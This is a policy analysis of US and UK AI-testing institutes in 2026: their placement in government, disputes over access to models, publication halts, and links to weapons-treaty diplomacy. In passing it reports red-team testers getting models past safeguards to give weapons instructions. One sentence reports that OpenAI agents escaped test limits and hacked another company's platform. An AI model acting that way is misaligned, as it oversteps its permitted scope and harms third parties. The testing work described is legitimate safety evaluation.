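*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called this "a significant institutional choice" because an intelligence agency would now lead the evaluation of commercial AI. Some proposed improvements would also give NIST only a minor role. In the Federation of American Scientists paper on the order, Mingyan Liu proposes that research centers check the tests, while NIST would only publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the companies that get early access to covered models.

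The order covers only hacking, so the center lost its lead on the subject that most worried the White House. It still handles testing for biological and chemical weapons, the subjects that matter most to the BWC and CWC.

### The memorandum of June 5

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. Klare dates it June 6, but the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gives June 5. The Secretary of State is first on the list of addressees, which also includes the secretaries of Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security. The Commerce Secretary, who was an addressee in 2024, is not on the list.

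The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum and its related guidance. That ended the institute's annual report to the president, the 30-day rule for sharing test results, and the plan for classified biological and chemical tests, unless other instructions had already replaced them. The new memorandum has a classified annex that may include some testing duties.

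The new memorandum gave the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director would review them. NIST specializes in measurement methods but has no part in this task. One reason may be that the memorandum mostly concerns AI that soldiers and intelligence officers will use themselves. Even the 2024 memorandum had left that kind of testing to the agencies that wanted to use the systems.

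The memorandum directs the Director of National Intelligence to study foreign AI and the threats it poses. It also directs State to write a strategy for working with allies and sharing the director's findings with them. The US center does related work, having evaluated DeepSeek's models and, in the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released for anyone to download. But the memorandum does not connect the center's work to either assignment. An American diplomat who follows it will get information about Chinese AI from the intelligence agencies, and will hear from the center only if someone takes the initiative to make contact.

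| Document | Tests for hacking | Tests for biological and chemical risks | Tests for nuclear risk | State Department's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of October 2024 | US institute (unclassified), NSA (classified) | US institute (unclassified); Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan classified tests | Energy Department | Strategy on international AI norms |
| Order of June 2, 2026 | Treasury, NSA and CISA lead; Commerce consulted | Not covered | Not covered | None |
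| Memorandum of June 5, 2026 | NSA and the Director of National Intelligence write general testing methods | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Strategy for sharing intelligence findings on foreign AI with allies |

### Three weeks without Fable and Mythos

A week after the memorandum, a dispute over access to two of Anthropic's models showed how such decisions were made in practice. The company and the administration were already at odds over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's Mythos model then proved so good at finding software flaws that both the company and the government wanted to limit who could use it.

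On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. According to Just Security, Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the flaw was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risks. The concern reportedly came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rather than from a government test.

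Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described who was making the decisions. Lutnick had signed the letter. Amazon had taken its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had helped reopen talks with Anthropic after Mythos appeared, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing the work of the departing AI advisers. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit.

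Transformer, citing Politico, lists two Commerce officials among those involved when Mythos first caused alarm: Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. Neither ran the center. Fall was not on the list and met Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. The center's testing had little effect on the outcome, and Transformer describes the center as also peripheral to the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

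Neither list includes a State Department official, though both come from reporters' sources and may be incomplete. Diplomats might have expected a prominent role in the decision, because the directive cut off allied governments that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in important computer systems.

The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. According to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*, Lutnick lifted them after saying that Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns. The center's staff may have helped reach that judgment, since Fall had been in the technical meetings. If so, the center influenced how the dispute ended more than how it began.

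In June, the month when the administration halted the center's public assessments, Republican senator Budd argued for more research by the center in *CAISI Letter* (2026). Copies went to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, to Wiles and to the NSA director, but not to the Secretary of State. The recipients are almost the same people whom the June 2 order put in charge or required those in charge to consult.

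Fall resigned in July. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quoted a Commerce spokesperson saying that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center as acting director. This gave the center its third leader in about three months.

### From government tests to company auditors

The White House finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework was voluntary and consisted of cybersecurity assessments. Transformer had written in July that the center was expected to play a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards. The center's staff may well do much of the technical work, because they are good at testing models, but the June order leaves the decision on covered models with the NSA director.

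On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

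To put the accord into practice, six companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor works for the company that pays it, and would presumably report a dangerous biological capability to that company first. Unless the companies agree to pass such reports to the government, a growing share of what people know about dangerous models could be harder for treaty delegations to obtain than the center's findings.

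A few days after the signing, Trump announced a new body to work on these issues, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also require the government and others to take part. The center now has to compete for attention with another new group close to the president.

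On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". NIST last changed its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, so it had adopted the new term within a day. The center took its latest name, CAISSI, that autumn. It still leads unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks, so this renaming, unlike the one of June 2025, seems to have changed little else.

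### Budget and staff

The center has about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is this year's half of a $10 million loan from a fund for modernizing government technology. Because a third of the budget is borrowed, it is hard to plan for specialists who would take years to train. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the center's budget, which implies a little under $90 million.

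Reliable staff numbers are harder to find. Transformer reports that the British staff is more than three times the size of the American one, but also that people in Washington regard the center's technical staff as among the best in the government. Paul Christiano, who was in charge of AI safety, was still on that staff in July. A small staff can do excellent tests, but it will struggle to do them while also attending interagency meetings, reading drafts and explaining results to several departments, which is how a finding reaches a treaty brief.

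Some evidence suggests that size affects results too. OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding weaknesses in GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable, but the same documents list none found by the US center. This is an imperfect measure, because the center may have reported weaknesses privately or in classified form. But other officials will be less likely to listen to an agency they rarely see credited with a discovery.

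### Ministry, legal authority or politics

The host ministry can't fully explain the center's limited influence, because Commerce hosted the center both in October 2024, when the president wanted a yearly report from it, and in June 2026, when two directives left it out. Security officials also weren't ignoring the Commerce Department as a whole, since the Commerce Secretary signed the most drastic order of the summer and later lifted it.

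Being in the Commerce Department may still have made the center easier to ignore. The 2026 memorandum went to the Energy Secretary but not the Commerce Secretary, so a center in the Energy Department would at least have reported to one of the recipients. The center's duties limit it to leading unclassified tests, and the White House wanted classified ones because of Mythos. A former official told CyberScoop that intelligence agencies had previously needed "a lot of hand holding" from AI companies to examine a model, and that the government now felt ready to test on its own. If that is right, the NSA's new role partly reflects a real ability to test models. The Treasury's role is harder to explain this way, because it has no more military expertise than Commerce and does not test AI models.

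Transformer puts more weight on the law. No company or agency has a legal duty to listen to the center, which clearly limits what it can do. But a lack of power over companies doesn't explain why the NSA gained influence and the center lost it, because the NSA's new process is also voluntary for companies and the June order expressly rules out a licensing system. The British institute can't compel anyone either, and Transformer considers it more influential than the center.

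The law matters more to how secure the center's place in government is. Its duties come from presidential documents and the Commerce Secretary, and a president can cancel them without Congress, as Trump did on June 5. A statute would have made that harder, which is the best argument for the House bill that would write the center into law. But a statute might not have changed the Anthropic decision, because the legal power that mattered in June was export control, which Commerce used without giving much weight to the center's tests.

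White House politics fits the timing best. In July 2025 the administration gave the center seventeen tasks. A year later the center was still in the Commerce Department and had the same legal powers, but the administration had fallen out with Anthropic, the center had lost a director who once worked at Anthropic, and the president's closest advisers had begun to handle decisions on individual models themselves. However, the arrival of Mythos would have drawn senior officials into the subject under any president. Much of the evidence on who influenced whom also comes from unnamed officials, who have their own reasons for describing events as they do.

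The center's distance from the State Department predates these quarrels, so it needs a different explanation. Under Biden, the White House favored the center and State was helping to launch the international network, yet State was not a founding member of TRAINS and was not included in the plan for classified biological tests. The officials who designed the system seem to have seen model testing as a job for agencies with laboratories and AI diplomacy as a matter of general norms. Better relations with the White House might restore the center's influence over which models companies can release, but the center would still have no reason to send a biological finding to State before a BWC meeting unless someone made that part of its job.

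## United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026: from the science department to the Cabinet Office

Britain's AI Security Institute worked closely with security bodies while it was part of a science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where it spent its first two years and eight months. By the time the government abolished DSIT in July 2026, the institute worked with the defense ministry's laboratory, the national cybersecurity agency and the Home Office, which is the interior ministry. A former official of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had also served as its interim director. The move to the Cabinet Office has mainly brought the institute closer to the prime minister, and nothing the government has published suggests that it also brought the institute closer to the diplomats who attend weapons-treaty meetings.

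### A chair with two bosses

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government modeled the taskforce on the COVID Vaccine Taskforce, which had the authority to make decisions quickly.

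Formally, the arrangement was more ordinary. The newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that it was part of DSIT. The department's top civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending, and the department's ministers answered for the taskforce in Parliament. Hogarth's line to the prime minister was in addition to this formal structure.

The taskforce had other connections to the center of government. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had led the prime minister's domestic private office. Its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. None of the board's seven initial members held a Foreign Office post.

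The board's membership shows that a team in a science department could get senior intelligence officials to take part within months, at least when the prime minister cared about AI and was about to host a summit on it. It doesn't prove that GCHQ told the taskforce much, because a board like this may meet rarely.

DSIT can't have been chosen for its expertise, because when Hogarth arrived in June 2023 it employed only one researcher on the most advanced AI, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. The taskforce also brought in outsiders, including Heidy Khlaaf, who led a security firm's work with it on hacking risks. She later criticized the institute's partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory.

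### Security work from the beginning

In November 2023 the government made the taskforce's research team permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because such tests require "access to very sensitive knowledge". The institute would therefore draw on the expertise of the defense and national security community. It would not regulate companies, certify any system as safe or decide on releases.

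The paper also gave the institute the job of sharing what it learned with policymakers, foreign partners, companies and the public. It named one channel into the rest of government, a team in DSIT that tracked AI risks. A diplomat working on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would count as a policymaker, but the paper did not mention weapons treaties or say who would pass the institute's findings to the diplomat.

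By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and Keast-Butler and Collins were still on its board. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), it had tested publicly available models for their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and found that even basic tricks got past their safeguards. It had also tested one advanced model before release. So the institute was doing work relevant to weapons within its first few months, under a science minister.

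That minister, Michelle Donelan, also handled some of the institute's diplomacy. She signed an agreement with the US Commerce Secretary for the two countries' institutes to work together on tests, and announced a partnership with Canada alongside a Canadian minister. These agreements helped the institutes' testers meet each other but did not put them in contact with arms-control diplomats.

### A new name in Munich

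On February 14, 2025, the next government's science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting attended by many defense and foreign ministers, but said the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

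That is mostly right, though the founding paper gave the institute a wider remit. It listed biased answers, discrimination and effects on democracy among the early subjects for testing. After the renaming, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other teams in the department. The change dropped some work, added a team on crime, and gave more prominence to existing security work.

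The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the defense partnership as a sign that Britain was turning toward using advanced AI in its defense and security services. The government described the partnership more narrowly, saying the defense ministry's laboratory would help assess the risks of AI. But a defense laboratory that learns what a model can do is unlikely to ignore its military uses.

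The Munich announcement also shows that a science ministry can have mixed motives. Along with the renaming, Kyle presented an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. Another team in the department had negotiated the agreement. The same minister was therefore responsible for both testing Anthropic's models and finding ways to use them.

### What each security partner does

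All the partnerships in the table below began while the institute was in the science department.

| Partner | What it is | Work with the institute | In place by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ | Signals intelligence agency | Director on the advisory board; former staff at the institute | September 2023 |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) | Partnership of departments, agencies, universities and a company | Research on AI and national security | November 2024 |
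| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Defense ministry's research arm | Assessing how well AI can help with science that has weapons uses | February 2025 |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of GCHQ | Expertise on hacking; planning for incidents with AI agents since October 2026 | February 2025 |
| Home Office | Interior ministry | Joint research with the institute's criminal misuse team | February 2025 |

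The partnership with Dstl is the most relevant to weapons treaties. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's scientists worked closely with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning abilities useful for both ordinary research and weapons. Kyle didn't explain how they divided the work. Presumably Dstl's specialists can judge whether an answer about a toxin would work in practice, while the institute's staff know how to get past a model's refusals. The arrangement is similar to what the US nuclear agency did for Anthropic. Dstl and the institute didn't need to share a minister to work together.

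The National Cyber Security Centre advises the government and the public on protecting computer networks. The institute draws on the centre's expertise when testing how well models can hack.

LASR is a looser arrangement. When ministers launched it in November 2024, it had ten partners, including GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the Foreign Office, two universities and the institute itself, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*. It was also meant to work with allies, starting with NATO members and the countries Britain shares the most intelligence with. Membership gives the institute's staff regular chances to meet people from these bodies, but it doesn't oblige anyone to share test results.

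The Home Office partnership is the clearest example of how to link the institute to another department, though it does not concern weapons treaties. Kyle created a team inside the institute to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. One of its first topics was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. A minister could have set up a similar team with the Foreign Office to study weapons, without moving the institute.

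Other connections come through staff, including the interim director from GCHQ, whom UK AISI named as Adam Beaumont. In May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, including former weapons inspectors, code breakers and people from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Staff had persuaded AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. A former weapons inspector may well know people who attend treaty meetings, but personal contacts do not replace an official channel.

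### The Foreign Office

The Foreign Office has no published link with the institute comparable to Dstl's or the Home Office's. It leads LASR, to which the institute also belongs, but LASR works mainly on AI and cybersecurity. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes the lab's purpose as managing risks to and from AI, building skills and making Britain a leader in AI security. A Foreign Office official on that program would probably work on hacking rather than on the BWC.

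Kyle's letter does not name the Foreign Office or the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, the unit that leads on weapons-treaty policy, among the institute's partners. It does mention "wider government" and "the national security community", and either phrase could cover them. GCHQ also provides an indirect connection to the Foreign Office, because the foreign secretary is responsible for GCHQ's work, but it is a separate organization.

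If the institute had found in early 2026 that a model could guide a beginner through making a toxin, any Dstl scientists who had worked on the test would have known at once. The Home Office might have heard through the joint crime team if the finding concerned a criminal plot. An official preparing for a meeting in Geneva would have depended on someone at Dstl or the institute to pass the finding on. Someone may well have done so in similar cases without any public record, since departments don't publish such contacts, but the government had not publicly instructed anyone to do it.

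### The move of July 2026

On July 22, 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services.

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a new AI Taskforce inside it to lead the government's overall AI strategy. The taskforce of 2023 had a similar name but tested models. The UK government's fact sheet puts the new taskforce in the prime minister's office and the institute in the Cabinet Office. The two offices are closely connected, but the fact sheet does not say that the institute answers to the taskforce.

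According to the fact sheet, the changes will help the civil service adopt AI faster and make the center of government more strategic. These official reasons have little to do with security. The same reorganization moved the Investment Security Unit, which checks business deals for threats to national security, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. That would have been odd if Burnham had wanted to gather security work at the center.

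The move also left one department in charge of both testing and promoting AI. In 2023 DSIT was responsible for the institute and for finding uses for AI in the public sector. The Cabinet Office now has both jobs, so a finding that a model is unsafe could still be awkward for colleagues who want hospitals or tax offices to use it.

On November 30, the page of the institute's website where it posted a letter to the prime minister still described the institute as part of DSIT, so government notices are a better guide to where it belongs.

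### Losing and regaining access to models

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, despite the institute's place at the center of government. The journalist Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing before the release of an Anthropic model.

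Later that month it emerged that the White House's cyber office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an administration official explaining that they were "American companies". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office had not given it the power to demand a model.

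On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for this, while he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

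The dispute reached senior politicians, which may have helped to settle it. When the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Burnham in Parliament about the missing model, Burnham replied that giving Narayan a seat at the cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But the institute's minister was already in the cabinet before the move, since Kyle and Donelan were both full members as science secretary. Narayan concentrates on AI, while they had a whole department to run. Narayan also has duties in the business department, according to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

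If the institute lost early access to models, treaty delegations would mostly get warnings later. The institute could still test a model after its release, but by then anyone with access could already be asking it about pathogens.

### Leung's departure and the October measures

Jade Leung's two roles show that an institute in a science department can have direct access to the prime minister. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung was already both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer well before the move to the Cabinet Office.

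Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. Leung then became vice-chair of the institute and security advisor to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office said a new adviser to the prime minister would be appointed "in due course". Leung can still pass the institute's findings to the taskforce, but presumably has less time to do so. So two months after the institute moved closer to the prime minister, it lost its most direct personal connection. The loss could have mattered more if the institute had been in a ministry further from the prime minister.

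The security measures that ministers announced on October 12 suggest what the center of government wanted from the institute. Ministers extended two trials in which AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. The institute and the NCSC began planning for serious incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Ministers also said they would consider whether operators of essential services should have to report AI accidents and near misses.

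The main measures dealt with hacking and AI agents, and none was about biological or chemical weapons. The Cabinet Office issued the announcement jointly with the institute, the NCSC and the culture department. The Foreign Office was not involved, but that proves little because the measures were mostly meant to protect Britain at home.

The announcement also promised support for AI verification, or checking claims about how a system was built and tested. Verification is a familiar problem in arms control, so it could eventually give the institute and the Foreign Office a reason to work together. They would probably start with agreements about AI itself.

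### The letter of November 29

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. The next day, Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees, and published the letter. The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it, according to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

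Burnham also announced a new cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Prime ministers rarely act publicly on government scientists' advice within a day, as Burnham did. The US center seems unlikely to have received such a response in 2026.

However, the letter is stronger evidence of access than of influence. Burnham told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking and had heard similar worries from several sources, including the companies. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. He may already have decided what to announce and wanted the institute's authority behind it. If so, he evidently still thought the institute's opinion would matter to the public.

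The subject also made it easier to get the prime minister's attention, because a warning that people may lose control of AI is a natural matter for someone in that job. A finding that a model helps with one step in growing a virus is much more specialized, and the official who needs it is likely to be several levels below the cabinet. The letter doesn't show that such a finding would reach that official as quickly.

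Burnham's plans do give the institute a job in diplomacy. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government has published no similar assignment for the BWC talks that resume in Geneva on December 7. Burnham's G20 plans also include keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", so the standards might touch on weapons, but their readers will mostly be officials who work on AI or economic policy.

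### Size and results beside the US center

The British institute outgrew its American counterpart long before it moved to the Cabinet Office. It grew from one researcher in June 2023 to over 30 in May 2024. In his October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) put the number of technical experts at over a hundred. In July 2026, Transformer estimated that the institute had more than three times as many staff as the US center. If the British total was about 100 at the time, the US center would have had roughly 30.

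Its funding was also more secure than the US center's, which was partly borrowed. The British government promised in the founding paper to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The government has since announced another £500 million for testing advanced AI, strengthening cyber defenses and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but hasn't said how much will go to the institute.

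In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute, and not the US center, with finding weaknesses. The institute's extra staff and money probably helped it find them. It did this work while it was still in the science department, so its move to the Cabinet Office can't explain the findings. The institute and the US center have agreed to share research and tests, and American help may have contributed to some of the British findings.

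A developer can credit the institute with finding a flaw, fix it and still release the model on the planned date. By contrast, Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos 5.1 when the White House asked it to. The British institute appears to have more influence than the US government on how developers fix their models, but it has far less on who gets to use them. The US center does not itself hold the government's power over access, so its own influence on developers is still hard to see.

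### What can be credited to the move

The reorganization clearly changed some things. The institute now belongs to the department responsible for AI strategy, its vice-chair advises a taskforce in the prime minister's office, and its minister specializes in AI. If two departments disagree about a test result, the people who can settle it are nearby. These things were not true in the same way when DSIT was one department among many.

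It is less certain that the move explains Burnham's attention. He became prime minister the same month, so the effects of the new location and the new leader are hard to separate. Any prime minister would probably have wanted to hear from the institute, because AI became more alarming during the summer and autumn. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked another company's platform, and in November the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined.

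Sunak's record is the best reason for caution. In 2023 he also took a close interest in AI, and the taskforce in DSIT reported to him directly. That October he published a government analysis of AI risks that included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Two prime ministers have therefore listened to the same body while it sat in two departments. A better test of the Cabinet Office as a host will come when a prime minister has lost interest in AI or faces an urgent crisis elsewhere.

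## What secrecy does to sharing findings

The host ministry seems to have limited say in what an AI safety institute may share. The danger of releasing the details, the developer's terms and the wishes of the president's or prime minister's staff all appear to matter more. The US center was in the Commerce Department in June 2026 when officials, including one from the White House, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. A science ministry ran Britain's institute, but the institute kept most of its results private for its first two years.

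### Three levels of sharing

An institute can put a test result in a public report, in a paper for a few allied governments, or in a classified assessment.

| Level | Typical content | Readers | Use at a meeting that includes rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Scores, methods and their limits, without dangerous details | Anyone | Delegates can quote it, hand out copies and answer questions about it |
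| Paper shared among allies | Fuller results and early warnings | Named governments | Allies can agree on a position beforehand, but can't cite the paper |
| Classified assessment | Tests that draw on weapons secrets or intelligence | Officials with clearance and a reason to see it | It can shape a delegation's instructions |

Russia, China and Iran all take part in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), so delegations can use only public reports as evidence in a full meeting. A paper shared among allies is most useful in the weeks before the meeting, when friendly governments are deciding which wording to support. The country that wrote the paper normally controls who else may see it, so a British diplomat would need American permission to quote an American paper.

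A classified assessment can influence a meeting without anyone mentioning it. For example, a government that secretly learned how a model helps make a toxin might tell its delegation to press harder for regular science reviews but never explain why.

Governments can also clear a single sentence from a secret paper for public use. A delegate could then say that a new model helps untrained people grow a virus, but not which model or how the testers knew. Allies might accept that, but a hostile delegation would probably ask for evidence the delegate couldn't give.

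Some unclassified results stay private too, because developers want confidentiality for unreleased models, whichever ministry tests them.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed his order on testing AI models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the US center to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. The pause was to last while the administration put the order into effect, and the center would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

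The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to fears that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That would be a good reason to withhold details of what a model can do, but a weaker reason to withhold every report. A struggle over responsibilities may also have contributed, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

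The Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter dated June 26 and released on June 30. Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that the center's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in its models.

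Budd supported the National Security Agency's role in testing and wanted it to work with the center. But Budd pointed out in the letter that the June order lets the NSA director decide when to share classified test results with developers and researchers. A security agency therefore controls the release of some findings about commercial AI, even though the center remains in a civilian department. Budd did not mention treaties or allied governments, but diplomats also lose evidence they can quote when the center stops publishing.

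### What the center has published since

The center was publishing assessments again within six weeks, starting with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai lets anyone download. It finished testing the model on July 8 and released the results on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). On July 23, the center and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2026). The center's news list at NIST also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and later drafts on testing methods and on responding to AI incidents.

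Of the two July assessments, the GLM-5.2 report is more relevant to the BWC because the one on Kimi K3 covered only hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The center also warned that anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

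A delegate could quote that finding in Geneva, but it would support only a narrow claim. The test measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show uplift. The center also kept the questions private, which is sensible for biology but prevents other governments from repeating the test exactly. They could still download GLM-5.2 and try their own questions.

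Whether the halt still applies to American models is less clear. Every model assessment on NIST's list since June concerns a Chinese model, which suggests that it does. But the center rarely published separate assessments of American models before the halt either. The last one on the list seems to be a joint test with Britain of an unreleased model, from when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The lack of such reports since June may therefore partly reflect the center's earlier practice.

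The center has also released some results for American models as comparisons. On CAISI's test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The center had tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. It published these scores five weeks after officials reportedly worried about Mythos, of which Mythos Preview is an earlier version. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment, published a week later, referred only to the "most cyber-capable U.S. models". The center may have been under tighter instructions by then, or the two institutes may have preferred not to single out companies.

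The administration does not seem to have announced an end to the halt. On November 8, ABC News published an Associated Press report that the center had stopped publishing its research, although the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments were already public. The administration probably relaxed the halt for Chinese models and kept it for full reports on American ones, but it could also be approving reports one at a time. Outsiders can't tell which, because the instruction is not public.

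The center's reports on Chinese models have become narrower too. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish its findings "as appropriate". In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the center's latest evaluations no longer covered this. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but none on propaganda. That omission is hard to explain by a fear that the findings would help weapon makers.

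Publishing mainly about Chinese models could weaken the center's evidence at a treaty meeting. If an American delegate cited GLM-5.2's answers on biology, a Chinese delegate could ask for the full results on American models, and the American might have none to share. Delegates from other countries could reasonably suspect that the US government had released only the results that suited it.

### Britain's report on trends

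Britain's institute (AISI) published its first broad account of its results in December 2025, while it was still in the science department. By then it had evaluated more than 30 models. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models had overtaken experts with PhDs at answering some biology and chemistry questions, and at working out why laboratory experiments had gone wrong. Both findings matter to the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention because practical laboratory help may be more useful to a weapon maker than textbook facts. The UK government said the report put "hard numbers" behind a discussion that had often relied on speculation.

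The Frontier AI Trends Report combines results from many models to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A diplomat could therefore use it to argue that AI is changing biology quickly, but not to raise concerns about a particular model. Combining the results also makes the report easier to use among rivals, since it contains no accusations against any country or company. The full test materials and the most dangerous answers presumably stayed private.

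The report came out at an unhelpful time for diplomats, on December 18, three days after that year's annual BWC meeting opened and four weeks after the deadline for working papers.

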